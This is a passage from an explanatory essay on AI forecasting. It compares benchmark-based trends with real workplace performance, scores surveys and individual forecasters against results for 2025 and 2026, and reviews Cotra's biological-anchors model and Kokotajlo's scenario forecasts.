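A trend can also continue without measuring what people care about. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares METR's chart with records of work inside AI companies. After an adjustment for unclear instructions and faulty tools, AI could handle tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI with an 80 percent success rate. Estimates from test scores were 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI.

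Part of the gap comes from how METR times its tasks. It hires people who have never seen the software, and someone who works on it every day might need only a tenth as long. That would still leave a three- or fourfold gap, perhaps because real work is messier than tasks a computer can grade. Naam also finds that the gap is growing. If so, the trend in test scores overstates both how much AI can do at work and how quickly it is improving there.

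### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

Around the end of 2024, 421 people took a survey about what AI would do in 2025. Epoch AI later compared their median forecasts with the results:

| | At the time of the survey | Forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine learning problems (human experts score 1) | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified, fixing software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
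| Cybench, hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, using a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

Most of the forecasts of test scores were close, and two were almost exact. This is impressive given how much the scores rose, though OpenAI's o3 model raised the FrontierMath score to 24 percent around the time of the survey, so some participants had less of the rise left to predict. The participants were also unusual, in that most had heard about the survey through social media or an AI newsletter, and half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030.

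Epoch AI looked at the reasons people gave for their forecasts. Some who guessed too low on Cybench had argued that the test was hard instead of extending the existing trend. Others thought companies would be reluctant to publish high hacking scores.

Participants' forecasts were furthest off on revenue. Many expected it to double or triple in a year, as it had been doing, but it grew almost fivefold. Even if they had known the true starting figure of about $6.4 billion, tripling it would have given only $19.2 billion. Participants also underestimated how much AI could help an amateur create a biological or chemical weapon. They gave a 30 percent chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating in that area to "high", which it did.

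Todd (2026) scored 18 months of AI forecasts, including his own, in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts also underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, but their predictions for the next six months would have been quite accurate if given six to 18 months instead.

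In August 2025, Todd predicted that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath by the end of 2026. AI passed that score in 2025 and reached 94 percent by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined revenue rate of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the companies reached $100 billion by July.

Todd gives two reasons for his errors. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he often guessed halfway between the old pace and the new one. He had also thought about test scores in the wrong way. Suppose a score rises from 2 to 4 percent in a few months. Someone who expects it to gain 2 points in each period of that length will forecast 12 percent after five periods, counting the first, while someone who expects it to double each time will forecast 64 percent. Doubling describes the early stages of these tests better, though it has to stop before 100 percent.

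A panel of experts made a similar error about a hard programming test at the end of 2025. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, their median forecast was a score of 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. An OpenAI model scored 33 percent soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that the test had only 15 problems, so the model had solved five. Earlier models had solved three between them, so the advance looks smaller than the scores suggest.

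Most forecasters were right that AI wouldn't have large effects on GDP or employment by now. The assumption that little would change has so far been correct for the economy as a whole, but not for AI's abilities or the revenue of the companies selling it. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect this if adoption is slow, although it doesn't show how long the delay will last.

### What AI researchers expected

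Researchers who answer surveys may each base their forecasts on a trend, a theory or a hunch. In Müller and Bostrom's *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), the median respondent gave machines an even chance of matching people at most professions by about 2040 to 2050. Another survey in 2016 asked 352 researchers about 32 specific milestones. After the release of ChatGPT, Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* judged that the researchers' timing had been about right overall.

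Their record on mathematics since then has been much worse. VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks* describes a 2023 survey in which researchers expected AI to take 27 years to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize. In December 2024, more than 1,000 researchers gave a median date of about 2054, according to Todd. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports a median 60 percent chance that AI would solve or substantially help solve one by 2040. Todd dates OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem to September 2026, about 28 years before the 2054 median. Alpöge and Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which the Lean and Mathlib communities certified as correct, followed in November.

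Todd had given this only a 7 percent chance of happening by the end of 2027. He had expected a wider gap between hard problems with known answers and problems that need a new idea. That was plausible, because students who do well on exams don't usually become great mathematicians, but in this case human careers were a poor guide to AI.

The wording of a question can change the answer by decades. In the 2023 survey, researchers gave a 50 percent chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that when researchers were asked instead about automating every occupation, the median was 69 years later. Yet an occupation consists of tasks, so a machine that can do every task better and more cheaply could also do every job. Researchers who answer two such similar questions so differently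 probably don't have a settled forecast.

### The human brain as a yardstick

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher, published a report that tried to predict AGI from the amount of computation it would need. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reviews her method and its results. She measured computation in FLOPs, which are single arithmetic operations such as a multiplication. Training GPT-3, the most advanced AI at the time, had taken about 10²³ FLOPs.

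Cotra then made several guesses, which she called biological anchors, about how many FLOPs it would take to train an AGI. Some started from the computing power of a human brain and varied how far ahead the AI would have to plan, from seconds to years. Another added up the computation in the brains of all animals throughout evolution. She took a weighted average of these guesses and estimated when developers would have enough computation.

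That date depends on how quickly computation becomes available. In a simplified version of the calculation,

years = log(FLOPs needed / FLOPs available) / log(yearly growth)

Effective computation grows through better algorithms as well as more and cheaper chips. An algorithm that halves the computation needed to train a model has the same effect as doubling the number of chips. If AGI needs a trillion times as much effective computation as GPT-3, developers would need about 22 years to reach that level at 3.6-fold annual growth, or about 12 years at 10.7-fold.

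Cotra's growth estimate was close to the first of these figures, and her median date for AGI was in the 2050s. Epoch AI's data later showed growth at the second figure. She was nearly right about spending and chip prices, but she assumed that algorithms would become about 30 percent more efficient each year, and they improved by about 200 percent.

Cotra took her figure mainly from one paper about image recognition, which found that a 2019 program needed 44 times less computation than AlexNet had needed in 2012 to do equally well. That is an efficiency gain of about 70 percent a year. She lowered the estimate because she thought progress toward AGI might be slower, since researchers couldn't test for it directly. Later research found that the apparent pace can differ about tenfold between easy and hard tasks. Matching AlexNet had become easy, while the best language models were attempting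 tasks with much more room for improvement.

Cotra warned that she spent less time on algorithms than on any other main part of her model. But she used fixed numbers instead of ranges for some of the most important quantities, which made the result look more certain than it was. In 2023, Davidson updated Cotra's model to include AI that speeds up AI research, which moved the median forecast to 2043. When another analyst put Epoch AI's figures into Davidson's version, the date became 2030.

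Astral Codex Ten concludes that the approach was largely sound but that one bad estimate made the forecast wrong. It notes that the choice of anchors hardly mattered, because the extreme ones canceled out and the most plausible anchor alone gives almost the same date.

*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* replies that averaging helps only if each guess has some connection to the truth. More than 90 percent of the computation in the evolutionary anchor took place in tiny worms called nematodes, and how much computing worms do has no obvious bearing on how hard AGI is to build. A method that produces such an anchor gives us reason to doubt its other anchors too, even if the errors happen to cancel.

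Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422* reports that a commenter found a similar weakness in the anchors based on the human brain. Cotra had to guess how much less efficient AI was than a brain, and settled on a factor of about 300, based partly on how dialysis machines compare with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. The commenter objected that most of these comparisons would have given about the same answer 20 years earlier or later, even though AI algorithms were completely different. This objection seems right, because these examples show how engineers' work tends to compare with nature's, but can't measure the state of AI in a particular year.

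Yudkowsky rejected the whole method when the report came out. He expected new ideas to make the calculation irrelevant, and he thought AGI would come well before 2050. Astral Codex Ten says this hasn't happened, because progress still comes mostly from more computation and better ways of using it. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* counts models that reason at length before answering as the kind of change Yudkowsky meant. These models did speed up progress, but developers built them on top of existing language models, so they are at most a mild version of what he predicted.

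One commenter on the Astral Codex Ten review suspected that social pressure had pushed Cotra toward a respectable date, and that she would have adjusted something else if her estimate for algorithms had been higher. Scott Alexander, who wrote the review, replied that she had almost no other research on algorithms to choose from, and that rounding the figure up instead of down would still have given a date that was too late. The commenter noted that Cotra had later shortened her forecast by changing about five other assumptions, so she did have choices. We can't tell from the report alone whether social pressure influenced her, but an author can more easily steer a model without noticing when it has many assumptions.

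AGI hasn't arrived, so the forecasts of the 2050s and 2030 can't be judged yet. In the spring 2026 survey, experts gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Their median date, if that happens, was 2050. Under their definition, AGI must outperform nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. If the experts are right, Cotra's date was good even though one of her main inputs was badly wrong. But the same panel has predicted slower progress than occurred on nearly everything researchers can already check.

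### Working through causes year by year

In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, Kokotajlo wrote a story called "What 2026 Looks Like." He started from existing technology, asked what the obvious next step was, wrote down his best guess for the following year and repeated this until he reached 2026.

In *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, Collier (2026) reviewed the forecaster's predictions with him. The forecaster had expected chatbots, because a model that predicts text well can be trained to hold a conversation. He expected models to spend longer on their answers, because a chatbot can write notes to itself while it works on a problem. He expected systems of cooperating agents, because several models can check each other's work. He also expected AI assistants by 2026. All of this happened. He also predicted that AI would have no visible effect on GDP by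 2026.

Kokotajlo's predictions about society and industry were worse. He expected a flood of AI propaganda and separate internets for people with different politics. He thought new chip factories would open faster than they did. He also thought developers would create agents by training language models on games such as Diplomacy, but they mainly used programming, mathematics and web research. He says he was somewhat lucky with the exact years. He also relied on trends, including Cotra's work on the growing size of models, so causal reasoning alone doesn't explain the story's success.

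The story was most accurate where one technical step led naturally to the next and companies had an obvious reason to take it, and less accurate where the outcome depended on politics or on how quickly people could build factories. A story with many steps is unlikely to be right in every detail, and this one might have attracted less attention if its predictions had failed.

Kokotajlo used the same method for *AI 2027*, which he published with colleagues in April 2025. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) used data up to July 2026 to raise their estimate of progress from about 65 to about 75 percent of the scenario's pace. The scenario predicted that AI would fix 85 percent of the problems on SWE-Bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best score then was 74.5 percent. It underestimated revenue, predicting that the largest AI company would be earning at a rate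 of $38 billion a year in September 2026, but Anthropic's rate was about $65 billion.

Even scoring a forecast can require judgment. The length of the tasks AI can complete has grown either 1.04 or 0.66 times as fast as *AI 2027* predicted, depending on which curve is used. The published graph contained a mistake and didn't match the model behind it, so the authors grade themselves on both curves. Todd still considers the scenario one of the most accurate forecasts of the period, though many critics accused its authors of writing science fiction.

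### From a few years to the far future

Forecasters' accuracy over the past few years has so far given little guidance about whose predictions of superhuman AI to trust. The tournament's organizers compared participants' accuracy on the 38 questions with their estimates of long-term risks, including the risk from AI, and found that the correlations were all close to zero. In Epoch AI's review, people who expected machines to outperform humans at everything by 2030 predicted 2025 about as accurately as people who expected it later.

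Two people can agree on next year's test scores and still disagree about whether the tests measure what matters. One may think a model with a perfect programming score could soon run an AI company, while the other thinks the job consists mostly of things no test covers.

Children's growth shows how a good short-term record can mislead. A typical five-year-old is about 110 centimeters tall and grows about 6 centimeters a year. Someone who extended this trend would make good predictions for the next several years, but she would also expect the child to be 2.6 meters tall at 30. She could not tell from her early successes when growth would stop, or whether it was about to speed up.

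Nobody has yet scored a forecast about a mind far beyond human ability, because no such mind exists. The forecasts above concern systems that people design, train and test. If AI begins to do all of its own research, the trends might bend sharply upward, or they might flatten because experiments still take time, and past test scores are compatible with either outcome.

According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, AI forecasters now equal or beat the best people on ordinary questions, such as who will win an election. About a year earlier, they did significantly worse when researchers tested them on conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash. Researchers are still measuring how well the forecasters' accuracy carries over to unfamiliar kinds of question.

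The next group of tournament questions will have answers in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1 percent chance, and experts gave it 9 percent.
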